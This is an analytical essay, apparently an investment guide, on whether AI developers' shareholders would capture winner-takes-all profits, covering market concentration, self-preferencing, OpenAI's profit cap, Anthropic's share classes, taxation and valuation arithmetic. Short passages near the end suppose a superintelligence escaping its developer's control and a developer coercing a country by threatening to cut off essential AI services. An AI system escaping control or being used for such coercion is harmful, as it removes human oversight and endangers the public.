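**Chips.** Nvidia sold about 90 percent of graphics processors, the main AI chips, in 2023, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Its gross margin was about 75 percent in its 2025 financial year, higher than any AI developer's at the time. So far, chips are the clearest case of the owner of a complementary asset taking much of the profit.

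**Cloud providers.** Amazon can profit from Anthropic's growth even if Anthropic doesn't, because it takes a fee when it sells Anthropic's models, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and owns part of the company. Grogan reports that by February 2026 Amazon, using its own estimates, valued the stake it had bought for $8 billion at $60.6 billion.

Owning the distribution evidently isn't enough to win customers who can tell that another product is better. Microsoft has 450 million paid business seats for its office software but had sold only 15 million for its AI assistant, Copilot, by early 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8 to 11.5 percent in about six months, and Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude to Copilot.

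**Customers' data and know-how.** A manufacturer's production records can make a general model much more useful, and the manufacturer owns them. Customers also learn how to get the most out of the model they use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if this experience is useful only with one developer's models, the developer may charge a low fee at first so that customers build up experience and stay later. This strategy works less well if customers can take their experience to another model. Customers switch models quickly today, which suggests that much of their experience carries over.

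Graylin co-wrote a study of 51 business deployments of AI that gives evidence that customers' own organisation matters. The median productivity gain was 71 percent when AI agents worked alone and asked people for help only when needed, compared with 30 percent when people had to approve the agents' work. Graylin infers that the gain goes to the business using the AI, not to the developer. The study shows that buying a good model isn't sufficient, but it can't show how much the choice of model matters because it covered only successful deployments.

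Google owns nearly all of these assets. It designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three largest clouds and has its own frontier models. Besanson puts its share of web search at about 90 percent, and its Android system runs on about 72 percent of the world's phones. Google could make money from AI through advertising even if the price of model access fell to cost. Meta similarly gave away its Llama models without threatening its advertising income. Google's assets beyond its models make it a safer investment if models become interchangeable, but they haven't made it the leader. In Besanson's figures, it had only 20 percent of business use of metered models, behind Anthropic's 32 percent and OpenAI's 25 percent.

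### How concentrated AI markets are

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market split 50, 30 and 20 percent scores 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. Four equal firms score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu applies the index to each step in making AI, with data to July 2026:

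| Market | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | Not given | About 490 |
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter | 19% | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

However, frontier models are highly concentrated by country. The index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68.

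The low scores for developers are weak evidence about profit, because the industry can look competitive or highly concentrated depending on what is counted. Counting models gives a failed model the same weight as the market leader. Akimitsu measured use, not revenue, on the OpenRouter marketplace, which leaves out direct purchases from Anthropic and OpenAI. Besanson's figures for business use give an index of at least 2,049 from the top three firms alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 percent of AI start-ups' revenue, the index for start-ups is at least 3,960.

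The index can also be a poor guide to pricing power. In Cournot's model, the average margin is the index divided by 10,000 and then by the size of the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of −1, an index of 2,049 gives a margin of about 20 percent, far below Anthropic's margin on serving customers. The difference is probably because buyers don't treat AI models as interchangeable, or because capacity is too scarce for rivals to undercut one another.

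Korinek and Vipra argue that the market may become more concentrated. Training a model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs little, so the largest seller can spread its training costs over the most sales. One model also serves many industries. Online platforms had similar advantages, and in many of those markets companies lost money for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

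In the three-firm example, each firm earns $9 billion before research, so the market can support three firms that each spend that much on research. If research costs triple while demand only doubles, each of the three would earn $18 billion before research and spend $27 billion on it. One would have to leave, and the remaining two would earn $32 billion each, enough to cover their research. If demand also triples, all three can stay. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the necessary investment or the expected profits will grow faster.

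So far, new developers have kept arriving. xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding in 2023. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. That count includes makers of cheap models, so fewer than eight may be close to having the best model. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because the five largest American technology companies planned to invest $660 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion the year before.

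### If the leader used its best AI itself

The best reply to this is that a leader wouldn't have to sell its AI. If competition drives down the price of tokens, a developer could keep its best model and use it to trade shares, design drugs or run companies. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an online essay, argues that developers will do this because an advantage loses value when others share it. For example, a trading firm keeps the whole profit if only it can predict a price movement, but if a second firm can too, they compete away part of the profit and split the rest.

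But trading is too small to justify current valuations. The essay puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI needs free cash flow of about $330 billion in year ten, and Anthropic needs $367 billion. Taking over the whole trading industry would not be enough for either company, even with no costs.

Using AI in-house also takes chips away from paying customers. At its best, Anthropic has reportedly earned $50 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity. An in-house trading business using 10 megawatts would have to bring in $500 million a year to match that, which seems possible. One using 1,000 megawatts would have to bring in $50 billion, which is about what the largest trading firms earn, according to the essay. The first in-house projects are therefore much easier to justify than later ones.

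A commenter on the essay asks why shopping centres rent space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Presumably the shops know things the landlord doesn't. Another commenter asks how a developer could protect an in-house business if open models match its AI within a year. A superintelligence might learn any trade quickly, which would answer the first objection but not the second.

Patents may be the best way to turn a short technical lead into lasting profit, at least in some industries. A developer that is six months ahead might use that time to discover and patent many drugs, and the patents would last for about 20 years, long after its rivals had caught up. Patents work less well for software or trading strategies, which rivals can more easily copy or work around.

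### Royalties, services and ownership stakes

A developer that doesn't want to run a drug company could take royalties from one. The world spends roughly $1.7 trillion a year on medicines, so a 5 percent royalty on all of them would bring in about $85 billion a year, a quarter of the cash flow that OpenAI needs in Peterson's main case. Owning the drugs would bring in more, but the developer would have to pay for trials and for the many drugs that fail. A new drug often takes about ten years to reach patients, and at a discount rate of 15 percent, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth 25 cents today.

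Peterson gives an example of how hard it can be for a developer to profit from its model's discoveries. GPT-5 proposed experiments for making proteins, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in its automated laboratory. The experiments cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40 percent, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Nobody has published whether OpenAI receives a royalty. If it doesn't, it earns only what Ginkgo paid to use the model.

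The robot maker Figure went further and replaced OpenAI's models with its own, so OpenAI lost even the fees. Figure's AI had to change constantly along with its robots, and Figure found OpenAI's broad aims a poor match for that. Peterson suggests that an outside developer works well when a customer can send it a clearly defined task, as Ginkgo did, but less well when the AI has to develop together with a product.

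Developers are also moving into services. OpenAI owns most of a separate company that installs AI for businesses, and Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers for similar work. Peterson compares this with Accenture, one of the largest consulting firms, whose free cash flow was $10.9 billion in its 2025 financial year. That is about 3 percent of what either developer needs in year ten, so a services business of that size would make little difference by itself, though it might also help by getting customers to use more tokens.

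A developer that owns part of another company gets only its share of that company's profits. If it owns 10 percent of a business that earns $5 billion, its share is $500 million, and other investors may be paid first. Axios reported that outside investors in OpenAI's services company receive a minimum return of 17.5 percent. OpenAI gets what is left after that, which could be a lot or nothing.

None of these sources of income comes close to the required cash flow at today's scale, though together they might in a much larger economy. An investor who relies on them should estimate each one separately and subtract its costs, because adding "drugs and robots" to a valuation without figures can justify any price.

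### Favouring its own products

A developer can also sell its best AI to everyone but give its own products an advantage. Anthropic sells access to its AI models to companies whose coding tools compete with its own, Claude Code. It could make their access slower or less reliable, or keep new features for itself.

Suppose a developer earns $50 a month from each user of its own tool and $20 from each user of a rival tool that runs on its model. If the developer slows the rival's service and 100 of the rival's users leave, it loses $2,000 a month in access fees. If 60 of those users switch to the developer's own tool, it gains $3,000 a month and is $1,000 better off overall. If only 30 switch, it gains $1,500 and is $500 worse off. If the rival had 1,000 users and moves them all to another developer's model, the first developer loses $20,000 a month in access fees.

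In Besanson's model, an AI company gains more from favouring its own product when that product has a high margin and the quality of the AI matters a great deal to users. It gains less when access fees are high or customers would leave. Besanson ranks Google and OpenAI as having the strongest incentives to favour their own products, and finds that Anthropic's incentive is mainly in coding tools. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that Anthropic treated competing coding tools worse than its own.

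The paper's numbers are much less reliable than its logic. It reports that Google would give its own products an advantage of 0.27 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, but with the paper's values for Google, its formula allows at most about 0.08. The model also has only one AI supplier, so it leaves out competition between suppliers, the main thing that stops a developer from mistreating its customers.

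A developer could instead withhold its best model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model can find security flaws. Besanson argues that profits from withholding a better model last as long as the developer keeps it private. That is true only if no rival builds an equally good one.

### Chips, power and time

Physical limits would slow even a superintelligence that its developer kept to itself. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008, according to Akimitsu. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. AI can design a factory quickly, but somebody still has to build it, and researchers running drug trials have to wait to see what happens to patients.

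Some of the scarcest inputs cost very little. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned its export to the United States in 2024. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1 percent to that cost. But a factory without gallium couldn't make the chip.

Scarcity also affects who gets the profit. In the example with three firms, the chips can serve nine quadrillion tokens and the developers make a combined profit of $27 billion. If many developers with equally good models competed to rent those chips, customers would still pay $4 per million tokens. But the developers would bid up the rent until they made no profit, and the $27 billion would go to the chips' owners.

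A developer that has already signed a multi-year lease on the chips at a fixed price would keep that money. Anthropic's compute commitments could therefore be very valuable if computing stays scarce, even if its models lose their lead. If computing becomes plentiful, Anthropic will be overpaying for it while its rivals have the spare capacity to undercut its prices.

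## Check whether shareholders would receive the profits

The fifth premise of the winner-takes-all claim is that shareholders keep the proceeds. Even if a developer builds superintelligence, stays ahead and earns an enormous profit, its shareholders gain only if some of that money can reach them. For outside shareholders, this depends on the company's own rules, how much governments take, and whether anyone would still honour shares in a world with superintelligence.

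### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, because it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the charity would get anything beyond that. OpenAI set the limit because it expected AGI to generate far more money than it would owe investors, and it wanted the excess to benefit everyone else.

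OpenAI later loosened the limit. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, to about 620 times the original investment by 2035 and more than 9,500 times by 2050. In May 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would replace the capped structure with ordinary shares. He wrote that the old structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

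The change took effect that October, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have tried to block it. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it still appoints the company's directors. If the March 2026 funding round diluted all owners equally, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22 percent, worth about $190 billion at that round's price.

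The Foundation gave up most of what it would have received in extreme outcomes in return for a share of the profits in ordinary ones. Suppose the caps had let investors receive a total of $1 trillion before the Foundation got anything. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps, but would receive $130 billion with a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion now. In this example, the new arrangement is better for the Foundation unless total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

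This looks like a trade made by someone who no longer expects a single winner, as Altman's letter suggests. But investors reportedly pushed to remove the cap, which would have cost them nothing if they were sure that profits would never reach it. They could have expected to reach it without superintelligence. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion when the first of them invested, they would have reached a cap of 100 times their money at a valuation of $300 billion, ignoring dilution. OpenAI reached that valuation in 2025 while selling subscriptions and metered access. Investors may also have wanted ordinary shares because they make it easier to list on a stock market.

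So the change is weak evidence of what anyone believed about superintelligence, and much better evidence that a company can renegotiate a promise to limit profits once the limit starts to matter. Here the renegotiation favoured shareholders, but some restrictions remain. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the agreement with the attorneys general got in the way of a listing at a reasonable valuation and OpenAI asked them to modify it.

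### Who decides what happens to Anthropic's profits

Anthropic's ordinary shares have no profit cap, but its outside shareholders have almost no say in how the company uses its profits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains how they work.

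| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, together at most 49.9% |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% on most matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the directors |
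| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | On a few specific matters |

According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their votes, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days.

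Each co-founder also holds about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own a little over 9 percent of the fully diluted total. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes. They would then receive less than 2 percent of any profit paid to shareholders but still have a majority of the votes. The gifts would cost other shareholders nothing, because they only change who owns the shares.

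The Public Benefit Fund is different because Anthropic gave it 846.8 million of Anthropic's own shares, which reduces everyone else's portion. Lichtenberg puts the fund's stake at about 5 percent, while *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) puts it at 6.5 percent. They probably used different share counts, since the fund has about 4.7 percent of the fully diluted shares and 6.4 percent of the issued ones.

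The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. They also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence spending mainly through their choice of directors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by people who helped design the trust, describes a check that investors once had on it. Using it required a large majority of stockholders, and the required majority grew over time. In the listed company, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A buyer of Class A shares therefore relies on the judgement of people whom ordinary shareholders can't replace.

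Those people don't have to maximise profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse such an offer.

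It also gives them more room to keep or spend profits. In 1919 Michigan's highest court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay shareholders more than $19 million. Henry Ford had held back special dividends, partly to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. Anthropic's shareholders would have a much weaker case if its directors could connect similar spending to the company's purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with enough stock sue if directors fail to balance the interests, but directors have a lot of discretion in how they do that.

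So far the duty has required few visible sacrifices. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders promise to keep advertising out of Claude and reserve the right to develop AI more slowly for safety's sake, even if Anthropic loses ground to competitors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's legal status. The duty would face a larger test if safety or public benefit required Anthropic to give up a substantial part of its revenue.

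Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends "in the foreseeable future", according to the prospectus Vonk quotes. This is normal for a growing company, and shareholders can benefit from retained profits by selling their shares at a higher price. Google went public in 2004, and its parent company didn't pay a dividend until 2024. But if Anthropic's directors spent extraordinary profits on the company's public purpose indefinitely, the shares could be worth little however much it earned.

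### What governments could take

American companies pay 21 percent of their profits in federal corporate tax, which leaves 79 cents of each dollar. Governments have taken far more from industries they considered unusually profitable. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent. Oil companies still invest there, partly because they can deduct much of their spending. During the Second World War, the United States taxed companies' "excess" profits at rates of up to 95 percent.

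A developer could move profits abroad more easily than an oil company can move an oil field, although its data centres and their power supplies would be hard to relocate. Governments would also have a strong reason to tax its profits. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls. If AI replaced most paid work, much of that revenue would disappear just as more people needed public support.

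Antitrust action wouldn't necessarily ruin shareholders. When the United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911, its shareholders received shares in the separate companies, and those shares soon rose in value. Compulsory licensing could hurt shareholders more. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. A similar order to share a leading AI model would let competitors undercut the developer's price, and the developer's shareholders wouldn't receive shares in those competitors.

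Nationalisation is more likely for AI than for most industries because AI has military uses. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) points out that governments have taken over factories mainly during major wars, whereas AI could matter to national security in peacetime too. It could help discover new weapons as well as run existing ones. Carvalho imagines the largest AI companies forming partnerships with the state and then becoming part of its security apparatus.

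The American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, usually at market value. But if it took over a developer and paid the market value of $2 trillion shortly before superintelligence made the company worth $50 trillion, the shareholders would miss nearly all of the gain. A government can also divert profits without taking the shares. The US government rescued the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and in 2012 changed the terms so that nearly all their profits went to the Treasury. Private investors kept their shares but received no dividends.

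A government can also take only part of a company. In August 2025 the American government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund, which can hold shares on the public's behalf. The effect on existing shareholders depends on what the fund pays. They lose nothing if it buys 10 percent of a developer at the market price, but they lose a tenth of their claim on all future profits if the developer has to issue the shares for free.

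The developers' leaders have made it harder to object to such measures. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reject a future in which a few institutions hold most of AI's "upside" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Amodei has warned of "personal fortunes well into the trillions", as Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

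However, governments may be slow to act, or reluctant to weaken a national champion while a foreign rival is close behind. In Carvalho's scenario, policymakers desperate for growth initially give AI companies special legal treatment that helps them buy up other industries. Shareholders could make large profits for some years before the state took control, if the company paid them or they sold in time.

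### A promise to share extreme profits

A developer could also promise in advance to give away part of an extreme profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out such a promise in 2020, in the full version of their Windfall Clause. It works like an income tax with rising rates, with brackets based on the company's profit as a share of world output. In their example schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output and a higher rate on each successive slice above that. The payments below assume world output of $120 trillion and a company profit of 5 percent of that, or $6 trillion.

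| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $960 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would pay about $971 billion a year, or 16 percent of its profit. If its profit were 1 percent of world output, or $1.2 trillion, it would pay $10.8 billion, less than 1 percent of that profit. If its profit were 20 percent of world output, it would pay about 34 percent of it. The clause would therefore have little effect on an investor who expects an ordinary business, while an investor counting on a winner-takes-all outcome would lose a substantial amount but keep most of the gain.

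A company might sign because the promise improves its reputation today and is unlikely to cost anything. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law already gives directors wide discretion over corporate donations, and that a company could make the promise a binding contract. Enforcing it would be harder, because the company could move profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed, or spend so heavily that it reported little profit. Even honest accounts could give odd results, like the $80 billion loss that Anthropic reported as its value rose.

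The beneficiaries would also need someone able and willing to sue. OpenAI's cap was a similar promise, which the company abandoned within about six years, before paying out anything close to the amounts the cap was meant for. A company with $6 trillion of profit a year would take in about as much money as the American federal government. It could fight a lawsuit for decades or lobby to change the law, so a clause would probably work only if a government also wanted to enforce it.

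If the clause took 16 percent of after-tax profit, shareholders would keep about 66 cents of each dollar earned before tax at today's American rate, and about 18 cents at Norway's oil rate. Even at 18 cents, shareholders of a company earning $6 trillion a year before tax would receive over $1 trillion. Heavy taxes alone therefore wouldn't make an investment in the winner worthless, but they would prevent its owners from receiving nearly all the value.

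### Whether ownership would survive superintelligence

OpenAI used to warn investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI. Some people go further and argue that AI companies' shareholders would never profit from superintelligence, however well the technology worked.

A share is an entry in a register that has value because the company normally honours it, a court can order the company to do so, and the state can enforce that order. For shareholders to receive profits, the developer also has to control the AI that earns them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A superintelligence that escaped its developer's control might produce great wealth, but shareholders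 would have no way to direct any of it to themselves.

Shareholders might not be paid even if the developer kept control. A company usually treats investors well because it may need more of their money and can't defy the courts. A small group in charge of a superintelligence might not need investors or the courts' approval. Russian shareholders in 1914 had legally valid stakes in a fast-growing industrial economy, but the new Bolshevik government took their companies within four years.

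Two other versions of the argument are weaker. One is that AI will make records so easy to forge that nobody can prove what they own. Registries could keep secure copies, require better proof of identity and use AI to help detect fakes. The other is that money will lose its purpose once everything is abundant. Food, software and medicine might become almost free, but land in a particular place would still be scarce, and so would electricity if people kept finding new uses for it. Money would still have value, even if having more of it made a rich investor little happier.

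The main reply is that capital would become more valuable if labour lost its value. Suppose an economy produces $100, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners of capital. AI then triples output to $300, but wages fall to $30 because machines can do most of the work. Owners receive $270, almost seven times as much as before. Someone who lives on wages has lost half their income and can't easily save enough to become an owner. On this view, a person who expects superintelligence has especially strong reason to own shares before it arrives.

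This reply is convincing only if property rights survive, so it doesn't answer the argument about control. It also supports owning capital in general rather than shares in an AI developer. If several developers had equally good models, competition could push their profits to almost nothing while the owners of chips, power plants, land and minerals collected most of the $270. An investor in Anthropic could then lose money even if they were right about the decline of labour.

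The threats to ownership also differ in whether they make AI shares less valuable relative to other shares. Human extinction would wipe out the value of shares in both Anthropic and an airline, so that risk is a reason to spend sooner but not a reason to prefer the airline. A government that seized only AI companies would leave the airline's owners unharmed, so the risk of seizure is a reason to value AI shares less than other shares with the same expected profits.

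### Power without profit

A developer can make enormous profits even if its shareholders receive little. Its accounts would show those profits, and anyone could see whether they went to taxes, went to a public purpose or stayed in the company. But a developer could also become extremely powerful without ever reporting extraordinary profits.

Suppose a country pays a developer $50 billion a year for AI that runs its hospitals, banks and power grid. Losing the service overnight would cost the country far more than $50 billion. The developer could threaten to withdraw the service unless the country paid more, and the extra money would appear as revenue. The developer could also demand a favourable law or the removal of a hostile minister, and neither would appear in its accounts. Carvalho compares this power to a national strike, with AI companies withdrawing essential services from a country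 or from businesses they dislike.

World output could shrink as power became more concentrated. In a worst case that Carvalho presents as possible but not likely, political and economic elites no longer depend on other people as workers or soldiers, so they have less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. People also stop investing in skills that AI already has, which lowers their own productivity. A leading developer might then own a much larger share of a smaller economy, and its profits could be far lower than proponents of the winner-takes-all claim expect.

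Competition between developers wouldn't remove all of this danger. In Carvalho's account, how concentrated the economy becomes depends on whether rivals can cheaply catch up with the leading models, but the weakening of democratic institutions and the loss of human skills don't depend on this. If AI were cheap and widely available, developers and their shareholders could earn little, while whoever controls robots, land or an army could still do without everyone else. Low profits at AI companies therefore wouldn't show that power was widely shared.

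Anthropic similarly already separates control from profit on a small scale. Its single Class F share carries a majority of the votes on most matters but no right to any profit.

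## Combine the scenarios into one valuation

An investor doesn't have to choose between the ordinary-business view and the winner-takes-all claim. A company's value is an average over everything that might happen to it, weighted by probability, so one sum can include both. With two outcomes, the sum is

$$V = pW + (1-p)B$$

V is the company's value today, B is the present value of its ordinary business, W is the present value of a win, and p is the chance of winning. If V is the market price, rearranging the formula gives the chance of winning that the price implies:

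$$p = \frac{V-B}{W-B}$$

Suppose a developer's ordinary business is worth $0.8 trillion, a win would be worth $50 trillion, and the company sells for $1.3 trillion. The price is $0.5 trillion more than the ordinary business is worth, and a win would be worth $49.2 trillion more. The implied chance of winning is 0.5 divided by 49.2, or 1.0 percent. If shareholders would keep only half of a win, the implied chance rises to 2.1 percent.

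The developer could also go bankrupt and leave shareholders with nothing. Including that possibility reduces the ordinary business's contribution to the average, so a win has to account for more of the price.

| Chance of failure | Implied chance of winning, if shareholders keep everything | If they keep half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The $50 trillion is also a guess. At a 10 percent discount rate, a win is worth that much if it pays nothing for ten years and then about $10 trillion a year, growing at 2 percent. At 15 percent, the same payments are worth just under $20 trillion, and the implied chance in the simplest case rises from 1.0 to 2.6 percent.

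### A probability nobody can measure

Raising the chance of winning from 1 to 2 percent adds $492 billion to the company's value, the same effect as making the ordinary business worth about 62 percent more. Albergotti would like to know how many tokens each developer produces a day, how many of them customers pay for, and how it divides its computing between training, inference and experiments. Those figures would improve the $0.8 trillion estimate for the ordinary business much more than the 1 percent estimate for the chance of winning.

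There are no similar past cases to count, and even a long record would not distinguish a 1 percent chance of winning from a 2 percent chance. If 100 similar companies had each tried to build superintelligence, the probability that none had won would be 37 percent if each had a 1 percent chance, and 13 percent if each had a 2 percent chance. A hundred failures would not be very surprising in either case.

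An investor who leaves the chance of a win out of the valuation is still assuming a probability, namely zero. In the example, that would make a fairly priced company look more than 60 percent too expensive. But someone who wants to defend a price of $3 trillion only has to claim a 4.5 percent chance of winning, and no quarterly report could disprove it. An investor should therefore settle on a probability before looking at the price.

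One way to combine the scenarios is to start from the five premises, whose invented odds of all holding came to 16 percent, or 4 percent if a win would probably prompt the government to intervene. If this developer has a one-in-three chance of being the winner, its own chance is 5.3 or 1.3 percent, and the company is worth $3.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion respectively. Those odds already allow for owners losing the proceeds, so halving the prize as well would count that risk twice.

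The most likely result is still a loss, because someone who pays $1.3 trillion has about a 99 percent chance of owning a business worth $0.8 trillion, 38 percent less than they paid. If an investor is convinced that the true chance of winning is 2 percent, the company would be worth 37 percent more than its price. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, that investor would still put only about 2.6 percent of their wealth into the shares and keep the rest in cash.

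### Counting the same thing twice

Forecasts for the ordinary business may already include very advanced AI. Damodaran's estimates of Anthropic's 2036 revenue ranged up to $1.5 trillion, which would be hard to reach with today's models. Suppose an analyst averages over every future they can imagine, including a 1 percent chance of a $50 trillion win from superintelligence, and values the company at $1.3 trillion. An investor who treats that as the value of the ordinary business and adds $0.5 trillion for superintelligence counts the same win twice and gets $1.8 trillion.

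To avoid this, the investor has to define a win before making the forecast. For example, a win could mean free cash flow above $5 trillion a year, and any smaller result would count as ordinary, however capable the AI is. Valuing a company at the same multiple of profit as other AI companies can repeat the mistake, because their prices may already reflect investors' hopes of a win.

A developer that cut its research to a minimum might have an ordinary business worth $1 trillion instead of $0.8 trillion, but it would probably give up its chance of building superintelligence. An investor can therefore include the value of that chance only when using the $0.8 trillion figure, which accounts for the cost of the research.

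### Rival firms' chances have to add up

If there is a 10 percent chance that a single developer wins, the developers' individual chances of being that winner can't add up to more than 10 percent. Suppose the prices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each implied a 4 percent chance. Each estimate might look reasonable alone, but together they add up to 16 percent, so at least one company is overpriced and an investor who bought all four would overpay.

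A rival's win would also damage a developer's ordinary business, because few customers would want its models if they could use a superintelligence instead. Suppose the example company has a 1 percent chance of winning. A 9 percent chance that a rival wins and makes the company's shares worthless would reduce its value from $1.29 trillion to $1.22 trillion.

### Shares that pay when wages collapse

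A dollar matters more to someone who has just lost their job. If AI companies' shares would rise most when wages collapsed, people might pay more for them than their average payoff justifies, just as they buy fire insurance even though it loses them money on average. Chen (2026) models this idea in *Hedging the Singularity*.

In the model, a sudden leap in AI has a small chance of happening each year. It raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, which leaves the household consuming 25 percent less. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times. Listed AI shares protect the household only partially, because it can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

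| Yearly chance of the leap | Chance that the leap causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction lowers the value of the insurance because nobody would be left to collect it.

At the model's level of risk aversion, a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after its consumption has fallen by 25 percent. If buyers valued a $50 trillion win that way, the $1.3 trillion price would imply a 0.3 percent chance of winning instead of 1.0 percent. The implied probability therefore depends on how much investors want protection as well as how likely they think a win is.

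AI agents wrote most of the paper. In a preface written without AI, Chen warns that one of its three propositions, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written. That error doesn't affect the figures in the table, which depend heavily on who sets the share price. If AI would double the consumption of the people who buy most of the shares, a dollar after the leap would be worth a sixteenth as much to them as a dollar today, so they would pay less for the shares.

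Public support could also remove the need for insurance. In a more extreme version of the model, the leap raises total consumption tenfold but halves the household's. A 30 percent tax on AI's owners, with about a quarter of the money wasted, would instead raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its level before the leap.

### What fast growth does to the discount rate

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either very fast growth or human extinction should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer more interest. In the simplest textbook model, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate.

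This partly offsets the size of the prize. If superintelligence raised annual growth by five percentage points, an investor might have to discount future profits at 15 percent instead of 10, which would cut the $50 trillion prize to just under $20 trillion. An investor who assumes explosive growth therefore can't keep using today's discount rate.

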